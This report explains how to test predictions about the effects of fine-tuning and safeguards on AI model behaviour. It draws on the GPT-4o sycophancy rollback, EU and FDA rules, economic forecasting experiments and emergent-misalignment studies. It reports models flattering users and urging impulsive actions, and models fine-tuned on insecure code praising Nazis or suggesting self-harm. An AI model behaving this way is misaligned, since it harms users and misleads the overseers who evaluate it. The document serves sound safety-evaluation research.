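# Predicting how fine-tuning and added safeguards will change an AI model's behaviour

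## What is being predicted, and what makes a prediction out of sample?

AI developers keep changing their models after the first release. They fine-tune them, which means training them further on smaller sets of data or rewards. They also add safeguards, which are measures meant to make a model's behaviour safer, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its outputs. Each deliberate change like this is an intervention. Predicting its effect means stating, before anyone has observed the changed model, how often that model will behave in a given way. The prediction is out of sample if the case it concerns was not used to build the prediction method.

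An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of expectations going wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several candidate changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on stored sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025.

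By Sunday, 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

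This was partly a failure of measurement, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, which the finished model already showed. It was also a failure of prediction, because good results for the separate changes did not carry over to the combination. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had previously limited sycophancy. It gave no measurements of the separate changes, so this explanation is plausible but not established. A better test suite might have stopped this launch. But ten candidate changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the option of making none, and no developer will train and test them all, so developers have to predict which combinations are worth building.

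### Models, fine-tunes and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. It writes by drawing a fragment according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are often billions of numbers. A long first phase of training adjusts the weights until the model is good at continuing a large body of text. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and adjusts them further.

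Developers can fine-tune a model in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good responses, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to make them more likely. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the starting model as the reference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI described supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as its routine for ChatGPT, with many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals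 shape the model's behaviour.

The choice of training method affects how much someone predicting the outcome can examine beforehand. A developer can read an entire supervised training set before training starts, but in reinforcement learning most of the responses that will shape the model do not exist yet, because the model produces them during training.

Low-rank adapters store a fine-tune in fewer numbers, and they work with any of these training methods. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This replaces a table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and *d* columns, with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The restriction limits what the fine-tune can change, so a finding about adapters may not hold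 for a fine-tune of all the weights.

Safeguards may sit inside the model or around it. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, so it changes the weights. Filters on inputs or outputs, special instructions and limits on who may use the model leave the weights unchanged, as did OpenAI's Sunday-night repair. An output filter is in one respect easier to predict, because a developer can run it over stored responses and count how many it would block. That count holds only while users keep sending similar requests. The developer can't predict the effects of refusal training this way, because it can change the response to any input, including inputs the developer never considered.

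### Rates, predictors and calibration data

Since a model draws its words at random, it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The quantity to predict is therefore a behaviour rate, the share of responses to a stated set of inputs that show a given behaviour. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 20 of 1,000 responses to a fixed list of prompts, its rate on that list is 2%. The same model might have a rate near zero on everyday questions and 40% on prompts from skilled attackers, so a rate means very little unless its inputs are stated. The rate also depends on who or what judges whether a response is dangerous.

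A predictor is anything that turns information available before the intervention into an expected rate after it. It can be a formula, a trained model or a panel of experts. Its calibration data are the observations used to fit or adjust it. The simplest predictor is the no-change baseline, which predicts that the rate will stay where it was before the intervention. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it predicts more accurately than this baseline.

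A held-out intervention is one whose results nobody used to build the predictor, not even to choose between candidate formulas. If a researcher fits five formulas, tests them all on a fine-tune that was set aside, and publishes the one that did best, that fine-tune has become calibration data, even though no formula was fitted to it.

### Four things a test can hold out

Researchers often report that a method works "on unseen data". That can mean at least four things.

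Most out-of-sample tests use new inputs and keep everything else the same. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a careful version, in which test data are never used to train the algorithm. They should also be independent of the training data and of the data used to choose between candidate models, and should generally come from different sites. Success on such a test supports a claim about the same model's behaviour on other inputs of a similar kind.

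A researcher can also hold out models, fitting the predictor on some and testing it on another, perhaps a larger one or one from a different developer. The same fine-tuning data may affect the held-out model quite differently because it starts from different weights.

A test can also hold out later periods, using only data from before a certain date for calibration. What users ask for changes over time, partly in response to the model. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on GPT-4o that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops.

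Finally, a test can hold out interventions, which may be more or less novel. The new fine-tune may use more of a familiar kind of data, data on another subject, or a different training method. It may also combine changes that the developer has tested only one at a time, as the GPT-4o update did.

If a formula predicts a model's behaviour accurately on new inputs, that is only weak evidence that it will do so after a new intervention. Suppose a developer wants to predict how often a model will comply with dangerous requests after fine-tuning. It measures the original model and two fine-tuned versions on 1,000 prompts, and finds that the compliance rate fits a formula of 2% plus one percentage point for every thousand training examples. It then tests the formula on the same three models with 1,000 new prompts, and after that on a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to fit the formula.

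| Model version | Training examples | Used to fit the formula? | Predicted rate | Rate on old prompts | Rate on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | Yes | 2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned on recipes | 1,000 | Yes | 3% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned on legal letters | 2,000 | Yes | 4% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned on role-play | 2,000 | No | 4% | 23% | 24% |

On new prompts, the formula is very accurate for the three versions it was built on. Its multiplicative error, the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller, is at most 1.05 for those versions but 6 for the role-play version. The role-play error is nearly the same on the old prompts, so the new prompts didn't cause it. The formula includes the number of training examples but not their content, which happened not to matter among recipes and legal letters.

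More prompts would not have helped. For a true rate of 4%, the typical chance error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, with 1,000 prompts, and 0.06 with 100,000. The developer would know the rates of the first three versions almost exactly but would still have seen only two fine-tunes. A rival formula that takes account of content could match those three versions equally well and predict 24% for role-play, and the developer could not learn which formula to trust by testing the same three versions on more prompts. The no-change baseline does even worse on the role-play version, with an error of 12 percentage points. A jump like the role-play version's is plausible, because in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to broad harmful behaviour.

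### Rules that rely on such predictions

Regulators depend on these predictions when they accept an old safety assessment for a changed model. The EU allows this in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI and Google, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

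The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. First, the developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The developer may then skip the independent external evaluation for that risk, and some access and reporting duties no longer apply. The comparison is between individual versions, so a fine-tuned model can qualify by comparison with its predecessor. The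 benchmarks measure capabilities, so a fine-tune that changes only the model's tendencies could leave every score unchanged. Whether the model qualifies would then depend on what the developer can foresee.

US regulation of medical devices relies less on prediction. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows a manufacturer to describe planned changes to an AI device in advance, together with the methods for developing and validating them and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised this plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, but must still test each one. In the 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA counted a failure to meet the performance criteria set in advance as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan would probably need a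 new application. The FDA therefore accepts in advance a procedure for measuring the changed device, though it must still judge whether that procedure would catch the harms that matter.

Few manufacturers use the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in which 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had such a plan. Language models will make these plans even harder to use. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change through their prompts, their guardrails or the underlying model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) noted that the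 discussion paper sets no policy. When another company owns the underlying model, the manufacturer can hardly list that company's next fine-tune in a plan.

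## How do you test a prediction about a change nobody has made yet?

Before making a fine-tune, a developer can test the method used to predict its effects by applying that method to a change someone has already made, without using the results of that change to make the prediction. The prediction about the new fine-tune can be checked only once the fine-tune exists. Economists developed tests of this kind because governments also want to know what a new tax or subsidy will do before they introduce it.

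### Why a fitted relation can break

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why a relation that fits past data well may fail after a change of policy. The forecasting models he criticised had the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y* describes the state of the economy, *x* stands for policy and other outside influences, *ε* is chance, and *θ* is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data and treated as fixed. To evaluate a new policy, they changed *x* and kept the old *θ*. Lucas objected that a new policy can change *θ* as well as *x*, because *θ* reflects how people make decisions, which depends partly on the policy they expect.

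His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's account, a producer sees the price of its own product before it knows how other prices have moved. If the price rises more than expected, the producer attributes part of the rise to stronger demand and makes more. Output then exceeds its trend by some multiple of the difference between actual and expected inflation. Suppose that multiple is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. A year of 4% inflation raises output by about 1%, and the relation looks stable in the data. If the government now makes 4% inflation permanent, economists relying on the old relation would predict 1% more output every year. But producers come to expect 4%, and the gain disappears. More data from the years of 2% inflation would only have made the economists more confident in the wrong forecast.

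Lucas also worked out how large such an error could be, using a tax credit for companies that buy new equipment. The forecasting method he examined treated every credit as permanent, but a company that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. In his model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*)

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital, *δ* is depreciation, *p* is the chance that an existing credit continues next year and *q* is the chance that an absent one appears. With *r* = 0.14 and *δ* = 0.15, a permanent credit (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.2) gives 1.31, so the true effect is about 4.5 times the forecast. Lucas thought that more realistic delays would probably reduce this ratio somewhat.

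He accepted that the big economic models forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which helps as long as policy stays much the same. He concluded that this success was no evidence that the models could compare the effects of different policies.

Lucas's argument applies to AI models in two ways. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, but users who run into it may rephrase their requests, much as the companies in Lucas's example respond to a tax rule. Fine-tuning can break the old relation even if users don't react, because it changes the weights that produced it. Lucas showed only that a fitted relation can break, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens after fine-tuning.

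### Hiding the result of a real intervention

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used a randomised experiment to test whether economists could have estimated a job programme's effect without one. In the mid-1970s, a US programme gave disadvantaged workers a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. Its operators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group, so the later difference in earnings between the groups, $851 a year for women and $886 for men, is a fair estimate of the programme's effect.

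LaLonde then set aside the control group and compared the participants with people from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have done. For men, the estimates ranged from a loss of $15,578, in a raw comparison with male heads of household, to a gain of $1,714. The standard check on such estimates was whether the participants and the comparison group had earned about the same before the programme. In the comparisons for women, an economist relying on this check would have chosen a bad estimate over a good one. One comparison group passed, with earlier earnings within about $100 of the participants', but gave an effect roughly 3.5 times too large. Another failed by about $1,500 but gave an estimate of $870, only $19 from the experimental result.

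Imbens and Xu (2025) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that newer methods sometimes do reproduce experimental results. They found that goodness of fit had given LaLonde little guidance. They recommend placebo tests, in which researchers apply a method to an outcome the programme cannot have affected, such as earnings before it began.

LaLonde tested after-the-fact estimates, made with methods that used the participants' later earnings. In their review of this research, *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) distinguish such estimates from real forecasts. In an early forecast, Daniel McFadden and colleagues predicted demand for the San Francisco BART railway before it opened, then compared the prediction with actual use. In 1985 David Wise fitted a model of housing demand only to families who had received no rent subsidy, then used it to predict how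 the subsidy had affected families who had received it.

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) ran a larger test of this kind on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that pays poor families whose children attend school regularly. The programme's evaluation randomly assigned 320 rural villages to receive the subsidy and 186 to go without. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about births, schooling and child labour to data from the villages without the subsidy, and from the other villages before payments started.

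None of these families had received a subsidy, so the model had to learn about its effect from something else. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages, which a family gives up when a child goes to school. Suppose a family has income *y*, its child could earn *w* by working full time, and the child spends a share *h* of the time in school. With a subsidy *s* for attendance, the family can spend

*y* + *w*(1 − *h*) + *sh* = (*y* + *s*) + (*w* − *s*)(1 − *h*)

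The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidised family that has *s* more income and whose child earns *s* less. Such families exist in the calibration data, so the model can predict the response to a subsidy from how schooling varies with income and wages. This works only if parents treat money from the two sources alike.

For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, predicted and actual attendance differed by less than one percentage point (74.9% and 74.4% for girls, 77.1% and 76.3% for boys). The model predicted an effect of about 10 points for girls, within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experiment found a smaller effect, usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school. *Assessing the Impact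 of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the published version, keeps the same design.

The result for boys shows why a test should score the predicted change as well as the final rate. The model tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so it could predict attendance with the subsidy correctly by overestimating the subsidy's effect. Similarly, a predictor could get a fine-tuned model's behaviour rate right by misjudging both the original rate and the size of the change.

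Todd and Wolpin point out in their review that when a forecast fails in a randomised experiment, the fault lies with the forecasting model, because the two groups were alike at the start. AI developers can make an even cleaner comparison by copying a model exactly, fine-tuning one copy and leaving the other unchanged.

### Running the test on fine-tunes

Suppose a developer has a predictor of how often a fine-tuned model will comply with dangerous requests. To test it, the developer first freezes the prediction by storing a dated copy of the predictor's code and settings, the predicted rates, the prompts, and the rules for judging responses. Without the judging rules, someone could later reclassify borderline responses to make the prediction look more accurate. OpenAI froze forecasts in this way before releasing models.

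Nobody who can still change the predictor should see the results. It is safest to make the prediction before training starts. If the fine-tunes already exist, a colleague can hold the results and release them only after receiving the frozen predictions.

The developer must also split the data by intervention, not by prompt, because a fine-tune isn't held out if the predictor has already seen its results on other prompts. Checkpoints from one training run should go on the same side of the split, as should repeated runs on the same data. This matters especially for predictors fitted to records of past training runs, which may contain several near-copies of the same run.

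A predictor's score means little unless you compare it with baselines. The first baseline to try is predicting no change, but a predictor should also beat the average change across past fine-tunes and the result of the most similar past fine-tune. If looking up the most similar fine-tune works as well, the developer has no reason to use a more complicated predictor.

Chance in training limits how accurate any predictor can be. A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Suppose the developer trains on the same data with three seeds and gets compliance rates of 18%, 24% and 30%, a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A predictor that knows only the data must give the same answer for all three, so its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) can't be expected to fall below about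 6 points on single runs. If the measured error is 7 points, the part due to the predictor is about √(7² − 6²), or 3.6 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of this limit, so the developer should repeat several different fine-tunes with different seeds.

After scoring the predictions, the developer reports all of them, including the misses. Todd and Wolpin's errors of 7 to 8 points for children behind in school help someone planning another subsidy more than a good average would, because they show where the model fails.

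### What counts as one test

Evaluating five fine-tuned models on 10,000 prompts each produces 50,000 responses but only five tests of a claim about fine-tuning, because all of a model's responses come from the same training data and final weights.

Suppose a developer tests a predictor on five fine-tunes with 10,000 prompts each. The true rates are around 20%, and the predictor's error varies between fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 10 points. Sampling adds about 0.4 points of noise to each measured rate, so the uncertainty in the predictor's average error is √((10² + 0.4²)/5), or 4.5 points. Using a million prompts per model would leave it at 4.5. Using fifty fine-tunes with only 100 prompts each would reduce it to 1.5 points, with a tenth as many responses. If the developer treated the original 50,000 responses as independent, they would calculate an uncertainty of 0.18 points,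 which is 25 times too small.

A perfect record on five fine-tunes proves little, because a predictor that fails on 45% of fine-tunes still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing five in a row. The calculation also holds only if the five are typical of what the developer will do next, which is doubtful if they all used the same training method. The Mexican study has the same limit, because its survey covered about 24,000 households but only one subsidy schedule. Todd and Wolpin also used their model to predict the effect of doubling the subsidy, which the experiment could not test.

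### Choosing a score

Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and a predictor estimates that three fine-tunes will raise this to 10%, 20% and 30%. The actual rates turn out to be 30%, 60% and 90%. Each prediction is exactly a third of the actual rate, so the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 1 even though every prediction is much too low. The table compares this predictor with someone who guesses 50% every time.

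| Score | Predictor (10%, 20%, 30%) | Constant guess (50%) | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of change | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Correlation | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error | 43 points | 26 points | 0 points |
| Typical multiplicative error (geometric mean) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average log-likelihood per response | −0.98 | −0.69 | −0.54 |

Direction of change is the weakest of these scores. If most fine-tunes in a collection raise compliance, a predictor can score well by always predicting an increase. Correlation is useful for ranking, so a developer who wanted the safest of the three fine-tunes would have chosen correctly here. But a developer with a release limit of 15% would have approved a model that complies with 30% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the predictions by three would fix them, but the developer can learn that factor only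 from the outcomes, and would then need new fine-tunes to test the corrected predictor.

Root-mean-square error is measured in percentage points and gives large misses extra weight, so it is a poor measure of predictions about rare behaviour. If the predicted rate is 0.01% and the actual rate is 0.1%, the error is only 0.09 points, although the behaviour is ten times as common as predicted. Multiplicative error, the factor by which a prediction is off, would be 10 in this case, but it gives no usable figure when a test finds no cases. Zero cases in 1,000 independent responses are still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. Multiplicative error also depends on which behaviour the developer counts. If the predicted refusal rate for dangerous requests is 99% and the actual rate is 90%, the multiplicative error is 1.1 for refusals but 10 for compliance.

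Log-likelihood measures how much probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the predicted rate is *p* and the observed rate is *q*, the average per response is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This average score is highest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, since a prediction of exactly zero scores minus infinity if the behaviour occurs once. However, the formula treats responses as independent, so adding up the scores of 50,000 responses can make a difference between two predictors look far more certain than five fine-tunes can justify. It is better for the predictor to give a range of possible rates for each fine-tune, with a probability for each rate, and for the developer to count each fine-tune once.

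### How results leak into predictions

Leakage occurs when information about the hidden results reaches the predictor. The obvious form is a test case that also appears in the calibration data. A language model used as a predictor may also have been trained on the published results. Leakage is hardest to notice when it comes from tuning, where researchers choose the settings that work best on the same outcomes the predictor is meant to predict.

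Suppose a researcher tries 32 settings on five fine-tunes, and none predicts the direction of change better than a coin toss. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one setting gets all five right is about 64%. To avoid this kind of false success, the researcher has to hold out each fine-tune in turn, choose the settings using only the others, and test them on the one held out.

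Economists call this kind of repeated adjustment "data mining". Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, analysed it with a mathematical model in which a government hires two modellers to predict the effect of an untried school subsidy. If the modellers see all the data and earn more for a better fit, they have a reason to keep revising their models until the fit looks good. Statistical penalties for complicated models don't solve this, because they apply only to the final version and not to the ones the modellers tried and abandoned. If the government hides some data and pays according to log-likelihood, the modellers do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

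Hiding data leaves the modellers less to learn from. Schorfheide and Wolpin acknowledge that perfectly honest modellers should use all of it. In their numerical example, the government did best by hiding half the sample and showing the modellers only families with the subsidy or only families without it. That example is highly simplified, so one half isn't a rule for AI developers. A developer can recover some of the lost information by refitting the predictor on all the fine-tunes after the test, but the refitted version needs its own test.

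### Leave-one-out testing and its blind spot

When there are few cases, researchers often hold out one, predict it from all the others, and repeat this until every case has been held out once. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used this leave-one-out design to test whether language models can stand in for panels of human experts. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and then revise. For these tests, Lorenz and Fritz used a single round and averaged the estimates of five experts simulated by one language model. The panels predicted how well AI agents would score on hacking benchmarks, but the same design works for predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

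On a benchmark called CyberGym, for example, a panel saw descriptions and success rates for 22 agents and estimated the success rate of the 23rd. Across three benchmarks, panels based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and the correlations between their predictions and the actual rates were 0.91 to 0.98. Predicting the average of the remaining results instead gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

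Lorenz and Fritz checked for leakage on Cybench, the only one of the three benchmarks that had partly appeared before the models' training data ended. When asked to recall agents' scores without any other information, the models had average errors of 18.9 and 13.4 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 for the panels. The panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, on agents whose results came out after the training data ended. Memorised scores therefore explain little of the panels' accuracy.

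The third benchmark, BountyBench, records how well ten agents detect, exploit and repair software flaws. Lorenz and Fritz hid one of these 30 results at a time rather than a whole agent, so the panel could still see the same agent's other two results. Even so, the average errors, 5.7 and 6.1 points, were larger than on the other two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.97, but much of it came from differences between the tasks, since most agents repaired far more flaws than they detected. The average correlation within a task was 0.71.

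The study drew on 36,661 individual task results, but these combine into only 73 success rates to predict. The panels were also overconfident. The ranges the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

On CyberGym, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel could see. Leave-one-out testing includes few such cases. Among 23 agents with different scores, only the best and the worst lie outside the range of the others, so 21 of the 23 hidden scores fall between known ones. The average error is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict an agent that beats all earlier ones. The panel could also use results from later models. One simulated expert estimated GPT-4o's score by comparing it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a much later model, but a developer predicting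 the next fine-tune has no later results. A more realistic test would order past fine-tunes by date, predict each one only from those before it, and separately report the errors on fine-tunes that went beyond anything seen earlier.

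## Why did experts fail to foresee emergent misalignment, and can it be foreseen now?

In late 2024, researchers studying something else noticed that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code had also begun to praise Nazis. They called this broad effect of narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke, Owain Evans and colleagues published the finding in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Before publishing, they asked other researchers to predict the result, and those researchers did not expect it.

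A useful forecast has to cover whether a fine-tune will cause emergent misalignment, how strong it will be, and where it will appear. Researchers can now name several kinds of training data that often cause it, but they can't reliably predict its rate for a new combination of model and data. They can partly predict which questions will get harmful answers, but only after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions.

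### The insecure-code experiment

Evans, the paper's last author, described the experiment on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o for one pass over 6,000 exchanges. In each, a user who seems to be a novice asks for code, for example to copy a file, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without warning the user.

The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and sometimes chose Gandhi and Martin Luther King, as an ordinary assistant might. When a user mentioned being bored, it sometimes suggested things that could seriously harm them. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers in thousands of samples.

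Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well the answer fits human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The coherence rule excludes nonsense, which a model damaged by fine-tuning might also produce.

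Several controls helped to isolate the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code gave misaligned answers only 1% or 2% of the time. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was still insecure. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o to comply with dangerous requests. This jailbroken model rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions, while the insecure-code model still refused most dangerous requests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and found a refusal rate of 98.1% on a standard test, against 99.0% for the original GPT-4o, so a developer who tested only refusals would have noticed almost no change.

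### What the experts missed

Betley's team surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers, asking them to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising. Evans said on AXRP that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect either. He didn't give the number of respondents or any estimates in either interview. The survey is good evidence that the result contradicted expert opinion, but it doesn't show how large the errors were or whether some experts did better than others. It also tested their ability to predict only one fine-tuning result.

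Experts had little evidence from which to predict emergent misalignment. Researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals or damage its abilities, and Evans first suspected that the team had simply broken the model. Nobody seems to have looked for a broader change in character. Evans thought the effect had not been hard to discover and that even the original GPT-4 might have shown it. His team came across it while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The insecure-code models rated their own alignment as low, so Betley asked them some open-ended questions to check whether the ratings were accurate.

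Experience with weaker models would also have been misleading, because fine-tuning on insecure code affects them much less. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that this behaviour looks malicious only to a model that recognises that the code has a security hole, that the user did not ask for one, and that nobody has told the user about it. He added that researchers don't fully understand the differences between models.

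Experts who expected nothing unusual were in effect using the no-change baseline for every question unrelated to code. That guess was nearly right for the model fine-tuned on secure code and badly wrong for the one fine-tuned on insecure code, although both fine-tunes used the same original model, training method and kind of task.

### Six per cent or twenty per cent?

The original paper reported that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on another 48. The team had registered the 48 questions before seeing any results, but had picked the eight because they produced interesting answers, and selecting questions this way raises the rate. The average over all 56 questions is about 8%. A forecast of 6% would have been right for the 48 questions but too low by a factor of 3.3 for the eight.

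In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the effect varied greatly even among the eight selected questions. The insecure-code model's average alignment score was 32 points below the secure-code model's on "What is your wish?", but the gap was under 3 points on the question about being bored. Replacing two or three questions could therefore change the overall rate a lot.

The rate also changed when the questions stayed the same. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for secure code. This confirmed that the effect occurs in GPT-4o, but its strength differed from the original result by a factor of 2.7. Newer models can differ even more. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Evans reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1. On AXRP, he recalled a rise from about 20% to something like 60%,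 though he wasn't sure of the figure.

### Does the effect depend on size?

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code and others on secure code for comparison, then repeated the training with a second random seed. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's.

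Five models showed a significant effect with at least one seed. An asterisk in the table marks a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
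| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. For three other models, whether the effect occurred depended on the seed. A developer who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B once could have concluded that it was immune, then found the effect when repeating the same fine-tune with a different seed.

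Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the effect's correlation with model size was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that consistent emergent misalignment requires more than about 200 billion weights, but their results don't establish that threshold. It is based on two models, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is as large as the larger of the two, didn't show a significant effect with one seed. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and its average effect was larger than Qwen3-235B's. A tiny change in Llama's scores would have lowered the threshold to 70 billion weights.

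The correlation is also uncertain. With 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, even if related models are treated as independent. GPT-4o's position relies on an outside estimate of its size. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge in an appendix that the largest models, or differences between model families, could be producing the correlation.

Other experiments make a general size threshold unlikely. The original study found some of its strongest effects in a Qwen coding model with only 32 billion weights, according to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they fine-tuned became misaligned, though larger models were affected more (a correlation of 0.90). Some of this misalignment may just be the trained behaviour, because many of the test sentences concerned harm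 and safety, which are close to medical advice.

A larger benchmark found no clear relation with size. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the harmful answers must have caused most of the change, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

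Insecure code was the only dataset without a closely matched control. Evans had described the prompts in the secure-code control as almost identical, but Domingues and colleagues found that the two sets share fewer than 5% of their prompts. The security-class control partly makes up for this, because it keeps the insecure code and changes the reason for writing it.

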